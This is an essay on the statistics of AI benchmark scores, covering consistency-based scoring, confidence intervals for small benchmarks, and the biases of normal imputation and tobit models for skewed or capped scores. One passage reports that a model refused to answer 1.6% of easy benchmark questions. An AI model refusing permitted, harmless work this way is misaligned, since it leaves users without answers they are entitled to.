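A model can answer the same question correctly five times and fail on the sixth. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures this kind of variation. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four close variants, and each model answers every question six times.

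Single-try accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. The stricter measure is the chance that a model gets all four variants right four times each. If $c$ of the six answers to a question are right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

This is 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. The family's score is the product of the values for its four variants, so one wrong answer out of 24 reduces it from 1 to 1/3.

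The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, which takes consistency into account, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. The stricter measure also shows larger gaps between models that score close together on single tries. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

Kelly and colleagues measure how likely it is that the worst of 16 answers is still right. This is an average of probabilities, not a percentile, but it serves the same purpose as a low percentile when answers are simply right or wrong. Percentiles themselves are not much use for such answers. If a model is right 97% of the time, the 5th percentile of its marks is 1 and the 2nd percentile is 0.

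A ceiling is much easier to reach on a generous version of the measure than on the strict one. All of the top eleven models score 100% if one right answer out of 16 is enough. On the strict version, wrong answer keys lower the ceiling more than usual, because one wrong key fails the whole family. If 1% of the keys were wrong, each in a different family, the ceiling would fall to 96%. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 families after checking for ambiguous questions, wrong keys and similar faults, and a later audit of the answers marked wrong flagged only 3% as possibly correct.

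Missing answers also have a larger effect on the strict measure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its runs, and refusals count as failures. If they counted as correct answers, its score on the strict measure would rise by 4.4 points, from 63.0% to 67.4%.

Some evaluations report ordinary percentiles across runs. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) tested nine AI agents in a simulated research environment, with 540 runs in all. The mean score was 14.1 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 20.6. The 25th percentile and the median were both 0, and the 75th percentile was 25. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation has its 25th and 75th percentiles at about 0 and 28, close to the real ones, but its median is 14.1, not 0.

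Here the scores cluster at the bottom of the scale instead of the top, and the pooled median depends on which agents took part. Five of the nine agents had a median of 0. Claude Opus 5's own scores had a mean of 40.0 and a median of 41.2, so they are much less skewed than the pooled scores.

### The ends of confidence intervals

The most common percentiles in AI evaluations are the ends of the error bars around means, though they aren't labeled as percentiles. A 95% interval usually runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of a distribution that describes the uncertainty of an estimate.

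For a benchmark score, the textbook interval relies on a normal approximation. If a model gets a share $\hat p$ of $n$ questions right, the interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

A model that answers 50 out of 50 questions correctly has $\hat p = 1$, so the square root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. This interval rules out any success rate below 100%, even though 50 correct answers are only weak evidence that the model never fails.

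The Wilson interval is one of two alternatives that Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend for small benchmarks in *Position*. It contains every success rate under which the observed score would be unsurprising. It still uses a normal approximation, but calculates the standard error from each candidate success rate instead of the observed score. For a perfect score, its lower end is $n/(n+1.96^2)$.

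The other alternative, which is Bayesian, starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. After $s$ right answers out of $n$, the uncertainty about the rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+n-s$. For 50 out of 50, the 2.5th percentile of this distribution is $0.025^{1/51}$, or 93.0%. The "exact" Clopper-Pearson interval instead uses the binomial distribution directly.

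| Method | 50 of 50 right | 49 of 50 right |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 100% to 100% | 94.1% to 101.9% |
| Wilson | 92.9% to 100% | 89.5% to 99.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 92.9% to 100% | 89.4% to 99.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 93.0% to 99.95% | 89.6% to 99.5% |

The last column corresponds to GPT-6 Astra's result on Chandra and colleagues' physics problems. The three alternatives nearly agree, so choosing among them matters much less than avoiding the normal approximation. With 50 questions, the normal approximation's interval extends above 100% for every score from 47 to 49 correct.

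Bowyer and colleagues also tested the methods on simulated benchmarks where they knew the true success rates. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated level even with fewer questions, but the Clopper–Pearson interval tends to be wider than necessary.

The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results many times, also did badly. It cannot estimate the uncertainty of a perfect score, because every resample is also perfect. Kelly and colleagues therefore switched to the Wilson interval for their scores of 100%. With 136 families, that interval runs from 97.3% to 100%.

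Unanswered questions can shift these intervals considerably. Suppose the test had 52 questions and the model left two unanswered. Leaving them out gives 50 out of 50 and a Wilson interval that starts at 92.9%. Counting them as wrong gives 50 out of 52 and an interval that starts at 87.0%. Multiple imputation should give a lower limit between these two, but it can also fail here. If the imputation model takes its success rate and standard error from the 50 observed answers, it will fill in two right answers every time. Both variances in Rubin's formula are then zero, so the interval around 52 out of 52 has zero width.

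## What normal imputation does to means, skewness and percentiles

When scores are missing at random, normal imputation usually gives a completed column with about the right mean and standard deviation. But its skewness is too close to zero and most of its percentiles are wrong, some by a fraction of a point and others by enough to give scores above 100%. Von Hippel, who did the central work on this, calculated the effect for a single skewed variable and then simulated tables with two and three variables. The calculations below apply his results to benchmark scores near a ceiling.

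### What a normal draw preserves

In the simplest case, a share $m$ of the scores is missing completely at random and the analyst has no other variable to predict them from. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, and $F(c)$ the share at or below a value $c$. The observed scores are a random sample, so their mean and variance are unbiased estimates of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ whatever the shape of the distribution. If there are many observed scores, the analyst in effect draws the missing ones from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$.

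The completed column is then a mixture of real scores $Y$ and normal draws $Z$. For any quantity that is an average of some function $g$ of the scores, the expected value in the completed column is

$$(1-m)\,E[g(Y)] + m\,E[g(Z)],$$

and so the error is $m\,(E[g(Z)] - E[g(Y)])$. With $g(y) = y$ this is the error in the mean, which is zero because $Y$ and $Z$ have the same mean. With $g(y) = (y-\mu)^2$ it is the error in the variance, which is zero for the same kind of reason. Nothing forces the two expectations to agree for other functions.

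For skewness, the function is the cubed distance from the mean. Normal draws are symmetric, so its average over them is zero. The completed column therefore keeps only a share $1-m$ of the true skewness, or half of it if half the scores are missing.

Percentiles depend on the share of scores at or below each value. In the completed column this share is

$$G(c) = (1-m)\,F(c) + m\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

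where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point. The 90th percentile of the completed column is the value of $c$ at which $G(c)$ reaches 0.9. It is correct only if the bell curve also happens to have 90% of its area below the true 90th percentile.

### Scores piled up near 100

Suppose the error rates of a large set of AI models follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 percentage points, so that the share of models with an error rate above $x$ is $e^{-x/10}$. (About one model in 22,000 would have an error rate above 100%, which is too few to matter.) A model's score is 100 minus its error rate, so most scores are close to 100, with a long tail below. They have a mean of 90, a standard deviation of 10, a skewness of −2 and a median of 93.1. The ARC-AGI-1 column is similar, with a mean of 89.7 and a median of 94.5. This example reverses and rescales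 von Hippel's, in which the variable is exponential with a mean of 1 and a long tail on the right.

Half of the scores are missing completely at random, and the analyst replaces them with draws from a normal distribution with mean 90 and standard deviation 10. For a score $s$ up to 100, the share of the completed column at or below $s$ is

$$G(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-(100-s)/10} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-90}{10}\right).$$

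Above 100 there are no real scores left to count, so the first term stays at ½.

The 95th percentile can be worked out by hand. At $s = 100$ the formula gives $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.841 = 0.921$, so almost 8% of the completed scores are above 100%. The formula reaches 0.95 when $\Phi$ is 0.9, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the normal curve's mean, so the 95th percentile is 102.8. Finding the median takes a little trial and error. About 62% of the normal draws and half of the real scores fall below the true median of 93.1. Together they make up 56% of the completed scores, so the completed median is lower, at 91.7.

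| | True scores | Completed column |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90 | 90 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 10 |
| Skewness | −2 | −1 |
| 1st percentile | 53.9 | 60.1 |
| 10th percentile | 77.0 | 77.1 |
| 25th percentile | 86.1 | 84.4 |
| Median | 93.1 | 91.7 |
| 75th percentile | 97.1 | 97.0 |
| 95th percentile | 99.5 | 102.8 |
| 99th percentile | 99.9 | 110.5 |

The 25th percentile is 1.7 points too low, but the 10th, which is much further out, is almost exactly right. The errors therefore don't grow steadily from the middle of the distribution towards its tails.

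The bias is zero wherever the true distribution function and the normal one cross. Here they cross at scores of about 77.5 and 97.4, which are the 10.5th and 77th percentiles. Between those points the completed column's percentiles are too low, and outside them they are too high. In von Hippel's right-skewed version, which mirrors this one, the median has substantial bias and the 90th percentile has almost none.

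Two different distributions with the same mean and variance have cumulative curves that always cross at least twice. The difference between their means equals the area between the curves, counted as negative where their order is reversed. Equal means make this area zero, so one curve can't stay above the other throughout, and equal variances rule out a single crossing. Normal imputation therefore always gets some percentiles right, but which ones depends on the true shape. Von Hippel notes, citing Demirtas, Freels and Yucel (2008), that for some other distributions the extreme percentiles are more biased than those near the median. An accurate 10th percentile for one benchmark is therefore no evidence that the 10th percentile will be accurate for another.

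The distortion also depends on how many scores are missing. If only 20% of the scores in this example were missing, the skewness would be −1.6, the median 92.6 and the 95th percentile 99.8. The 99th percentile would still be an impossible 106.4, because about 3% of the completed column would lie above 100.

The assumption of normality causes these biases, so they can arise even without imputation. Von Hippel expects similar biases when someone fits a normal distribution directly to the incomplete data by maximum likelihood. In the example, the 95th percentile of the fitted curve is $90 + 1.645 \times 10 = 106.4$, which is even worse than the 102.8 from the completed column, where half the scores are real.

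### More data does not help

In a short column, chance errors in the observed mean and standard deviation add further error, which shrinks as the column gets longer. The gap between 93.1 and 91.7 would remain even in a very long column, because it comes from the shape of the normal curve.

This bias matters more in larger tables. The median of $n$ observed scores from this distribution has a standard error of roughly $10/\sqrt{n}$ points. With 50 observed scores, that is 1.4 points, about as large as the bias that normal imputation adds when another 50 are missing. With only 19 observed scores, as in the ARC-AGI-3 column, chance differences in which models were tested would shift the median more than normal imputation does. With 5,000 observed scores, the standard error is 0.14 points, a tenth of the bias. A 95% interval around the median of the completed table would then be less than a point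 wide and exclude the true median.

Replacing the normal model is also riskiest in small samples, because flexible methods need more data to estimate a distribution's shape. Näf (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation*, generally favours flexible methods but suggests that a parametric one, such as linear regression with normal draws, may be better for fewer than about 200 observations. Most columns of benchmark scores have fewer than that.

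Imputation was unnecessary in the example. The observed scores already have the right percentiles, apart from random error, and normal draws can only distort them. Von Hippel makes the same point about single variables in general. Imputation becomes useful when the chance that a score is missing depends on another variable in the table, such as the score on an older benchmark.

### Imputing around a regression line

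The analyst then draws each missing score from a normal distribution around a regression line. The scores themselves can have any amount of skew, as long as the true relationship is linear and the scatter around the line is normal, with the same spread everywhere.

Von Hippel gives an example in which a complete variable $X$ is exponential and $Y$ equals 1 plus $X$ plus a normal error. $Y$ is somewhat skewed because $X$ is, but if values of $Y$ are missing at random, a linear regression on $X$ with normal draws is exactly the right imputation model and reproduces every percentile of $Y$ in a large sample. To tell whether normal imputation will distort a column, an analyst therefore has to check the residuals as well as the column's skewness.

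Scores near a ceiling rarely meet this condition. They can fall much further below the regression line than they can rise above it, and the ceiling makes the relationship between benchmarks curved. This is closer to the opposite case in von Hippel's example, where values of the skewed $X$ are missing and the analyst has to predict them from $Y$. The regression of $X$ on $Y$ is curved, because $X$ can't go below zero, and its residuals are not normal.

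### Draws and best guesses

Many imputation methods fill in the prediction without adding random error. This is usually worse than drawing from the wrong distribution. Without any predictor, the best guess for a missing score in the example above is the mean, 90. Filling half the cells with 90 leaves the column's mean unchanged but reduces the standard deviation from 10 to 7.1. The median falls from 93.1 to 90, and the 10th percentile rises from 77.0 to 83.9.

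Filling in predictions alone can also distort relationships between variables. Näf generated 5,000 pairs of normally distributed values, deleted about half the values of one variable completely at random, and imputed them by regression. The true slope from regressing the complete variable on the imputed one was 1. The estimated slope was about 1.5 with predictions alone and about 1.03 with normal draws around those predictions.

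People often choose between imputation methods by hiding some known values, imputing them and calculating the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between imputed and true values. Näf, Scornet and Josse (2024), in *What is a good imputation under MAR missingness?*, argue against this because it rewards methods that fill in averages. They propose comparing whole distributions, for instance with the energy distance. For a real score $Y$ and an imputed score $Z$ it is

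$$2E|Y-Z| - E|Y-Y'| - E|Z-Z'|,$$

where $Y'$ and $Z'$ are further independent draws from the same two distributions, and all four are independent of each other. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the example with the exponential error rates, the two criteria come to opposite conclusions:

| Values filled in | Root mean squared error | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| 90 every time | 10.0 | 4.7 |
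| Draws from the normal distribution | 14.1 | 0.5 |
| Draws from the true distribution | 14.1 | 0 |

Filling in 90 every time gives the lowest root mean squared error, and a bell curve does as well as the correct distribution. Root mean squared error is therefore a reasonable measure if the analyst wants the most accurate guess for one particular model, but it is seriously flawed if the completed column will be used for percentiles.

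Näf's guide mainly tests imputation methods by how well they recover a percentile. The variable is uniform between 0 and 1, so its true 10th percentile is 0.1. Values are missing at random, but in a way that makes the observed ones unrepresentative, and their 10th percentile is about 0.106. Three flexible methods that draw values at random came close to 0.1. Two methods that fill in predictions, missForest and nearest-neighbour imputation, did worse than ignoring the missing values. The published comparison confirms that random draws matter for percentiles, but it does not include normal draws, so it does not show how much error they would cause.

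### The two-variable simulation

Von Hippel's simulation measures the errors caused by using a normal regression to impute a skewed variable. Each simulated table has 100 rows, with a skewed variable $X$ and a variable $Y$ equal to 1 plus $X$ plus a normal error. The simulation then deletes half of the $X$ values and keeps all of the $Y$ values.

He drew $X$ from chi-squared distributions with 1, 2, 4 and 8 degrees of freedom, whose skewness falls from 2.8 to 1. (With 2 degrees of freedom the distribution is exponential.) He set $R^2$, the share of the variance in $Y$ that $X$ accounts for, to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

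He also deleted $X$ values in three patterns. In the first, every value had a 50% chance of going missing. In the second, the chance rose with the rank of $Y$, which removed mainly large values from the long tail of $X$. In the third, the chance fell with the rank of $Y$, which removed mainly small values near the peak. The values were missing at random in all three patterns because $Y$ was complete.

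This makes 60 combinations, with 100 simulated tables for each. Von Hippel imputed every table five times, averaged the five estimates, and compared them with the true values. The relative biases of the unmodified normal regression were:

| Missing values | Mean of $X$ | Standard deviation of $X$ | Skewness of $X$ | Slope of $Y$ on $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | 0% | −1% | −47% | −1% |
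| Mainly near the peak | −10% | +15% | −54% | −9% |
| Mainly in the tail | −8% | −22% | −54% | +14% |
| Average | −6% | −3% | −52% | +1% |

The averages support von Hippel's conclusion that normal imputation is tolerable for means, standard deviations and regressions but not for the shape of a distribution. They also make normal imputation look safer than it is, because errors in opposite directions nearly cancel. The average bias of −3% for the standard deviation comes from errors of +15% and −22%, and the slope looks almost unbiased for the same reason. A real table has only one pattern of missing values, so this cancellation doesn't reduce its error.

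Lee and Carlin, in *Multiple imputation in the presence of non-normal data*, raise this objection to the averaging. They also object that all of von Hippel's variables are skewed to the right. For normal imputation without modifications, the second objection carries little weight. If you replace every value by 100 minus that value, the regression and its draws simply flip over with the data, so an error rate with a long right tail and a score with a long left tail give the same results. (This is not true of methods that first take a logarithm or a root.)

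The percentage bias in the mean changes when the variable is flipped. If $X$ is an error rate with a mean of 10 points, a bias of −10% makes the estimated mean error rate 9 points. The estimated mean score is then 91 instead of 90, a relative bias of 1.1%.

It also shows which row of the table applies. A skewed error-rate distribution peaks close to zero, where the strong models are. The missing scores are mainly near the peak when developers drop a saturated benchmark, and mainly in the tail when a tester skips the weak models. Imputation would thus tend to give a dropped benchmark a mean score that is slightly too high and a spread that is too wide.

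These biases arise because the relationship between $X$ and $Y$ is curved. At both very low and very high values of $Y$, the true average of $X$ lies above the straight line. If the small values are missing, the analyst fits the line to the larger ones and extends it downwards, where it drops below the curve and soon below zero, which means predicting benchmark scores above 100%. If the large values are missing, the extended line falls below the curve at the upper end. Either way, the imputed values are too small on average. Their spread is also wrong, because $X$ varies much more around the line at high values of $Y$ than at low ones, and the analyst applies the scatter from the observed region to the missing one.

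Näf and colleagues say an ideal imputation method should draw values from a distribution, capture curved relationships and keep working when the observed and missing cases come from different regions of the data. Linear regression with normal draws does the first but not the second, so it fails at the third whenever the relationship is curved.

Lee and Carlin's own simulations are larger, with 2,000 tables of 1,000 rows for each scenario and 11 shapes for $X$, including left-skewed and two-peaked ones. Half the values of $X$ were missing. When they were missing completely at random and $Y$ was linear in $X$, normal imputation gave almost no bias in the mean of $X$ or in the slope, whatever the shape. When the chance that a value was missing depended on $Y$, the mean had some bias, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true mean too rarely. When $Y$ depended on the logarithm of $X$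 instead, the estimated relationship was biased even with values missing completely at random. Regression results are therefore reliable only if the relationship is close to a straight line, which is doubtful for two benchmarks if one is saturated.

### How much a good predictor helps

The bias in skewness barely depended on how skewed the variable was, at −55% for the most skewed distribution and −50% for the least skewed. It depended far more on how well the predictor explained the variable, averaging −62% when $R^2$ was 0.1 and −24% when it was 0.9.

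For values missing completely at random, one can derive this effect. $Y$ is $X$ plus a constant and a symmetric error, so its average cubed distance from the mean is the same as that of $X$. The line that predicts $X$ from $Y$ has a slope equal to $R^2$. Multiplying a variable by $R^2$ multiplies its cubed distances by $(R^2)^3$, and the symmetric normal draws add nothing. The imputed values therefore have $(R^2)^3$ times the true skewness, and a column with half its values imputed has

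$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + (R^2)^3\right)$$

times the true skewness. With an $R^2$ of 0.5, which many analysts would consider respectable, the imputed half retains only an eighth of its skewness.

Averaged over the five values of $R^2$, the formula gives a bias of −38%, while the simulation found −47%. The difference probably comes mostly from the small samples. Skewness calculated from 100 long-tailed values tends to be too low even when none are missing, because the rare extreme values that contribute most to it are often absent from the sample. Some of the −52% overall average bias therefore probably comes from the skewness estimate rather than the imputation. Von Hippel's comparison with the true skewness does not separate the two.

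The simulation reports skewness but no percentiles. For the benchmark example, however, the same reasoning gives the percentiles too. Suppose that half of the scores are missing completely at random, as before, but that every model has a score on a second benchmark, equal to its score on the first plus a constant and a normal error. The analyst imputes from a regression on the second benchmark. In a very large table, the results are:

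| | True scores | No predictor | $R^2 = 0.5$ | $R^2 = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewness | −2 | −1 | −1.13 | −1.73 |
| 1st percentile | 53.9 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 55.2 |
| 10th percentile | 77.0 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| Median | 93.1 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 92.5 |
| 95th percentile | 99.5 | 102.8 | 102.5 | 100.3 |

A predictor with an $R^2$ of 0.5 hardly improves the percentiles. Even with an $R^2$ of 0.9, about two fifths of the error in the median remains and the 95th percentile is still above 100%. These conditions are favourable, since the second benchmark has no ceiling and the scores are missing completely at random.

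The biases are similar when the data include more variables. When von Hippel added a complete third variable $Z$ that depends on both $X$ and $Y$, the average biases for $X$ were −5% for the mean, −2% for the standard deviation and −51% for the skewness. The slope of $Z$ on $Y$ was also off by 4% on average, although neither $Z$ nor $Y$ had any missing values. Because $X$ and $Y$ are correlated, an error in the estimated effect of one biases the estimated effect of the other.

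### Evidence on percentiles

Apart from such calculations, the evidence that normal imputation distorts percentiles comes from several smaller studies. *Imputing continuous data under some non‐Gaussian distributions* (Demirtas and Hedeker, 2008) compared normal imputation of single variables with imputation from two more flexible distributions. Von Hippel cites it, along with simulations by He and Raghunathan (2006) and by Demirtas, Freels and Yucel, as showing that normal imputation estimates the mean and variance consistently but biases many percentiles.

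*Imputation under non-normal distributions* reports that, in Demirtas, Freels and Yucel's results, means held up well against skewness, heavy tails and multiple peaks when there were more than 400 rows, even with 75% of one variable missing. But the variance was less robust and could be off target in smaller samples, and few score tables have 400 rows.

A later simulation, in *Quantile Regression-Based Multiple Imputation of Missing Values* (Kleinke, Fritsch and colleagues, 2021), compared normal imputation with a method that directly models percentiles conditional on other variables. An example of such a percentile is the 90th percentile of scores on a new benchmark among models with the same score on an old one. When the errors were not normal or their spread was uneven, the direct method gave unbiased results across large parts of the distribution and had a clear advantage over fully parametric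 models. Kleinke and colleagues accept only up to a point the common defence of normal imputation, that multiple imputation is robust in general. They warn that even methods with a reputation for robustness tend to give biased results when the data are highly skewed.

Von Hippel encountered the problem when he and two colleagues wanted to estimate percentiles for the change in body mass index (weight divided by height squared) of 358 children between the ages of 3½ and 18. Each child was supposed to be measured every six months, but some measurements were missing. Body mass index is skewed to the right, and the skew grows as children get older. The heaviest children were missing a number of measurements, so the upper percentiles depended directly on imputed values.

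He knew that a normal regression would estimate the average of a skewed variable with little bias, but the team needed percentiles. With or without a transformation, they had difficulty finding an imputation model that produced plausible values for the 90th or 95th percentile. An expert on this exact problem could not get usable upper percentiles by adjusting a normal model, although the size of the errors is unknown because there was no complete data set to compare with.

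The team solved the problem by imputing the change in body mass index from one measurement to the next, rather than the index itself. The distribution of these changes is roughly symmetric, with only slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution. A later paper by the same three researchers, *How much do children's body mass indices change* (von Hippel, Nahhas and Czerwinski, 2015), reports percentiles, skewness and other statistics for changes over 6 and 12 months.

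An analyst of benchmark scores could likewise impute a developer's gain from one model generation to the next. This may work in the middle of the scale, but it probably won't work near a ceiling, because gains there are also skewed.

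## Capped scores: what the data still determine

When scores are missing at random, normal imputation is fairly safe for a mean but unsafe for percentiles. With capped scores, nearly the reverse is true. Many percentiles of the models' ability are exactly right without any imputation, but the mean depends on differences in ability that the benchmark did not measure.

The cap matters only if the analyst is estimating ability. If the analyst only wants the share of tasks each model completed, a score of 100% is already exact, and replacing it with any other value adds an error.

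### Percentiles below the ceiling

Let $X$ be the score a model would get if the scale continued past the ceiling $c$. The recorded score is

$$Y = \min(X, c).$$

Take any value $y$ below the ceiling. If $X$ is at or below $y$, the ceiling has no effect and $Y$ is the same number. If $X$ is above $y$, then $Y$ is above $y$ too, either because it equals $X$ or because it equals $c$. So

$$P(Y \le y) = P(X \le y) \quad \text{for every } y < c,$$

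and every percentile of $X$ that lies below the ceiling equals the same percentile of $Y$. The argument doesn't assume a normal curve or any other shape. If 16% of the scores are capped, all percentiles up to the 84th are right.

The mean is different:

$$E[X] = E[Y] + E[\max(X-c,\ 0)].$$

The last term is the average overshoot above the ceiling, counting uncapped models as zero, and the table contains no information about it. If the best model were a thousand points better, the mean of $X$ would rise but the table would not change. The standard deviation and skewness are even more sensitive to scores above the ceiling, because they square or cube distances from the mean.

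In the ARC-AGI-1 column, ten of the 37 scores are at 98.5%. By a common interpolation rule, the percentiles up to the 72nd depend only on the other 27 scores, so the median is 94.5% however good the ten tied models are. The mean of $X$ is at least 89.7%, and it rises by 0.27 points for every point by which the ten models' average $X$ exceeds 98.5%.

Real ceilings rarely cut scores off this cleanly. They compress the scores of strong models well before any model reaches the maximum. Percentiles can handle this too, because if $h$ is any increasing function, the 60th percentile of $h(X)$ is $h$ applied to the 60th percentile of $X$. Koenker's *Censored Quantile Regression Redux* uses this property to justify percentile methods for capped data. The model with the median ability therefore also has the median score, even if the benchmark compresses differences near the top. Means lack this property.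 Since ability has no natural unit, "mean ability" also depends on the scale chosen.

(Because of luck, $X$ describes how well a model did on one run, not its long-run success rate.)

### Imputing capped scores as if they were missing

Suppose $X$ follows a normal distribution with a mean of 92 and a standard deviation of 8 across a very large group of models, and the test caps scores at 100. This is the best case for normal imputation, because the distribution it assumes has the correct shape. The cap is one standard deviation above the mean, so 15.9% of the models are capped.

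An analyst who keeps the 100s as ordinary scores gets a mean that is too low by the average overshoot,

$$8\,[\varphi(1) - (1-\Phi(1))] = 8\,(0.242 - 0.159) = 0.67,$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve. The mean comes out at 91.3. Dropping the capped models is worse. The remaining scores have a mean of $92 - 8 \times 0.242/0.841 = 89.7$ and a standard deviation of 6.35, by the usual formulas for a normal distribution with one end cut off, which von Hippel also uses.

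The third option is to recode the 100s as missing and run ordinary imputation software. It takes the mean and standard deviation from the uncapped scores and draws the rest from a normal curve with mean 89.7 and standard deviation 6.35. About 95% of these draws fall below 100, although each of them stands for a model that reached 100. Below the ceiling, the share of the completed column at or under a score $s$ is

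$$G(s) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-92}{8}\right) + 0.159\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-89.7}{6.35}\right),$$

which gives the percentiles in the last column here:

| | True values of $X$ | 100s kept | Capped models dropped | Capped models imputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 92.0 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| Standard deviation | 8.0 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 10th percentile | 81.7 | 81.7 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
| Median | 92.0 | 92.0 | 90.4 | 90.3 |
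| 95th percentile | 105.2 | 100 | 98.7 | 98.8 |

Imputation gives almost the same results as deletion. Normal imputation kept the mean accurate when exponential error rates were missing at random, but here the mean is 2.3 points too low. The estimated 95th percentile is below a score that 16% of the models reached. The median would have been correct if the analyst had left the column unchanged.

This happens because capped values are not missing at random, not because of the shape of the curve. *Evaluation of regression methods when immunological measurements are constrained by detection limits* (Uh, Hartgers and colleagues, 2008) makes the same point about blood measurements too low for a laboratory to quantify.

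### The tobit model

A tobit model, named after the economist James Tobin, who proposed it in 1958, treats a capped score as the statement "at least $c$". It assumes that $X$ is normal and looks for the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ that make the recorded scores most probable. The quantity to maximise is the likelihood

$$L(\mu,\sigma) = \prod_{y_i<c} \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{y_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right) \times \prod_{y_i=c} \left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right].$$

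Each uncapped score contributes the height of the bell curve at that score to the likelihood, and each capped score contributes the area under the curve above the ceiling. If the analyst has a predictor, such as an older benchmark, a regression line $a + bx_i$ replaces the mean $\mu$.

Two equations show why this works in the example. Since 15.9% of the scores are capped, the ceiling must be one standard deviation above the mean, so $\mu + \sigma = 100$. For a normal curve cut off at that point, the mean of the remaining scores is 0.288 standard deviations below $\mu$, so $\mu - 0.288\sigma = 89.7$. Subtracting the equations gives $1.288\sigma = 10.3$, so $\sigma = 8$ and $\mu = 92$. Maximum likelihood also uses the exact positions of the uncapped scores, but in a very large sample it gives the same values.

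The 95th percentile is then $92 + 1.645 \times 8 = 105.2$. An analyst who needs a completed table can draw each capped value from the part of the fitted curve above 100. Those draws average 104.2, which brings the column's mean back to 92.

All of this assumes normality. Powell (1984), in *Least Absolute Deviations Estimation for the Censored Regression Model*, explains that least squares in ordinary regression converges to the right answer for a wide range of error distributions, but that with capped data, estimators built on normal errors converge to the wrong answer when the errors have another shape. They can also do so when the errors are normal but more spread out for some cases than for others. Arellano and Bover (1986), in *Estimating Contaminated Limited Dependent Variable Models*, cite calculations by Arabmazar and Schmidt in which the bias from non-normality could be substantial,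 depending on how much of the population was censored (capped).

An analyst can check part of the assumption, because the percentiles below the ceiling are known. For the ARC-AGI-1 column, the same two equations give a mean of 91.6 and a standard deviation of 11.3. A normal curve with that mean also has a median of 91.6, but the column's median is 94.5. Leaving out the one very low entry, 22.7%, narrows the gap, but the fitted median of 93.1 is still below the actual one, which is at least 94.5. With so few models, some of this difference could be chance. Still, the original fit misses the median by about three points, so it is weak support for its estimate of 110 for the 95th percentile.

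### The unseen tail

Passing this check would not show that scores above the ceiling follow a normal distribution. Two variants of the example keep everything below 100 the same, with 15.9% of the models capped, and change only the distribution above the ceiling. In the first, the share of models more than $t$ points above 100 shrinks exponentially, as $0.159\,e^{-t/5.25}$. In the second, it shrinks more slowly, as $0.159\,(1+t/10.5)^{-2}$. The constants make both density curves join the normal curve at 100 without a jump.

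| Tail above 100 | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.0 | 105.2 | 110.6 |
| Exponential | 92.2 | 106.1 | 114.5 |
| Power law | 93.0 | 108.2 | 131.3 |

The recorded scores have the same distribution in all three cases, so a tobit model returns 92 and 8 every time, and no goodness-of-fit test on those scores can tell the cases apart. The 99th percentile differs by more than 20 points across the cases, but the mean differs by only one point because few models are capped. Being unable to determine the mean can therefore be a mild problem in practice, while estimating an extreme percentile beyond the ceiling is close to guesswork.

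Economists have dealt with capped data for decades. To protect privacy, the US Current Population Survey replaces very high incomes in its public files with a threshold value, which is called top-coding. *Measuring wage inequality under right censoring* (2020) compares several ways of estimating the average wage above the threshold. The estimates differed little in years when few wages were capped, such as 1992 to 2005. In the years after 2007, more wages were capped, and the Hill estimator, a standard method, underestimated by more.

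Jenkins, Burkhauser and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring inequality using censored data*, fit a flexible distribution to capped income data and draw several values for each capped income, so the results reflect the uncertainty about the tail. The distribution has four parameters, two more than a normal curve, and allows a long upper tail.

The 2009 working-paper version by Jenkins and colleagues examines a simpler repair, which replaces each capped income with the average of all capped incomes in its group. The Census Bureau calculates these averages from its internal records. The resulting inequality estimates were too low in every year from 1995 to 2004. They also looked more precise than they were, so some changes over time appeared statistically significant. With multiple imputation on the internal records, inequality did not change significantly over the period.

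The researchers could make this comparison because they had access to those internal records, in which only about 0.5% of people had a capped household income, compared with 2.1% to 5.7% in the public files. For AI benchmarks, the nearest equivalent to such records is a harder test. ARC-AGI-2 scores are a better guide to the order of the ten models that tie on ARC-AGI-1 than any tail fitted to the ARC-AGI-1 scores could be.

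### Averages over several benchmarks

For household incomes, capping can affect more than the top percentiles, which limits the percentile result. The survey caps each of 24 kinds of income separately, so a household can exceed the threshold for one minor source while its total income is modest. Jenkins and colleagues found that the tenth percentile of income among capped households in the internal data was only at the 55th percentile of the whole population in 1995, and at the 87th in 2000. They warn that the ratio of the 90th to the 10th percentile, which researchers use partly to avoid top-coding, does not avoid it entirely.

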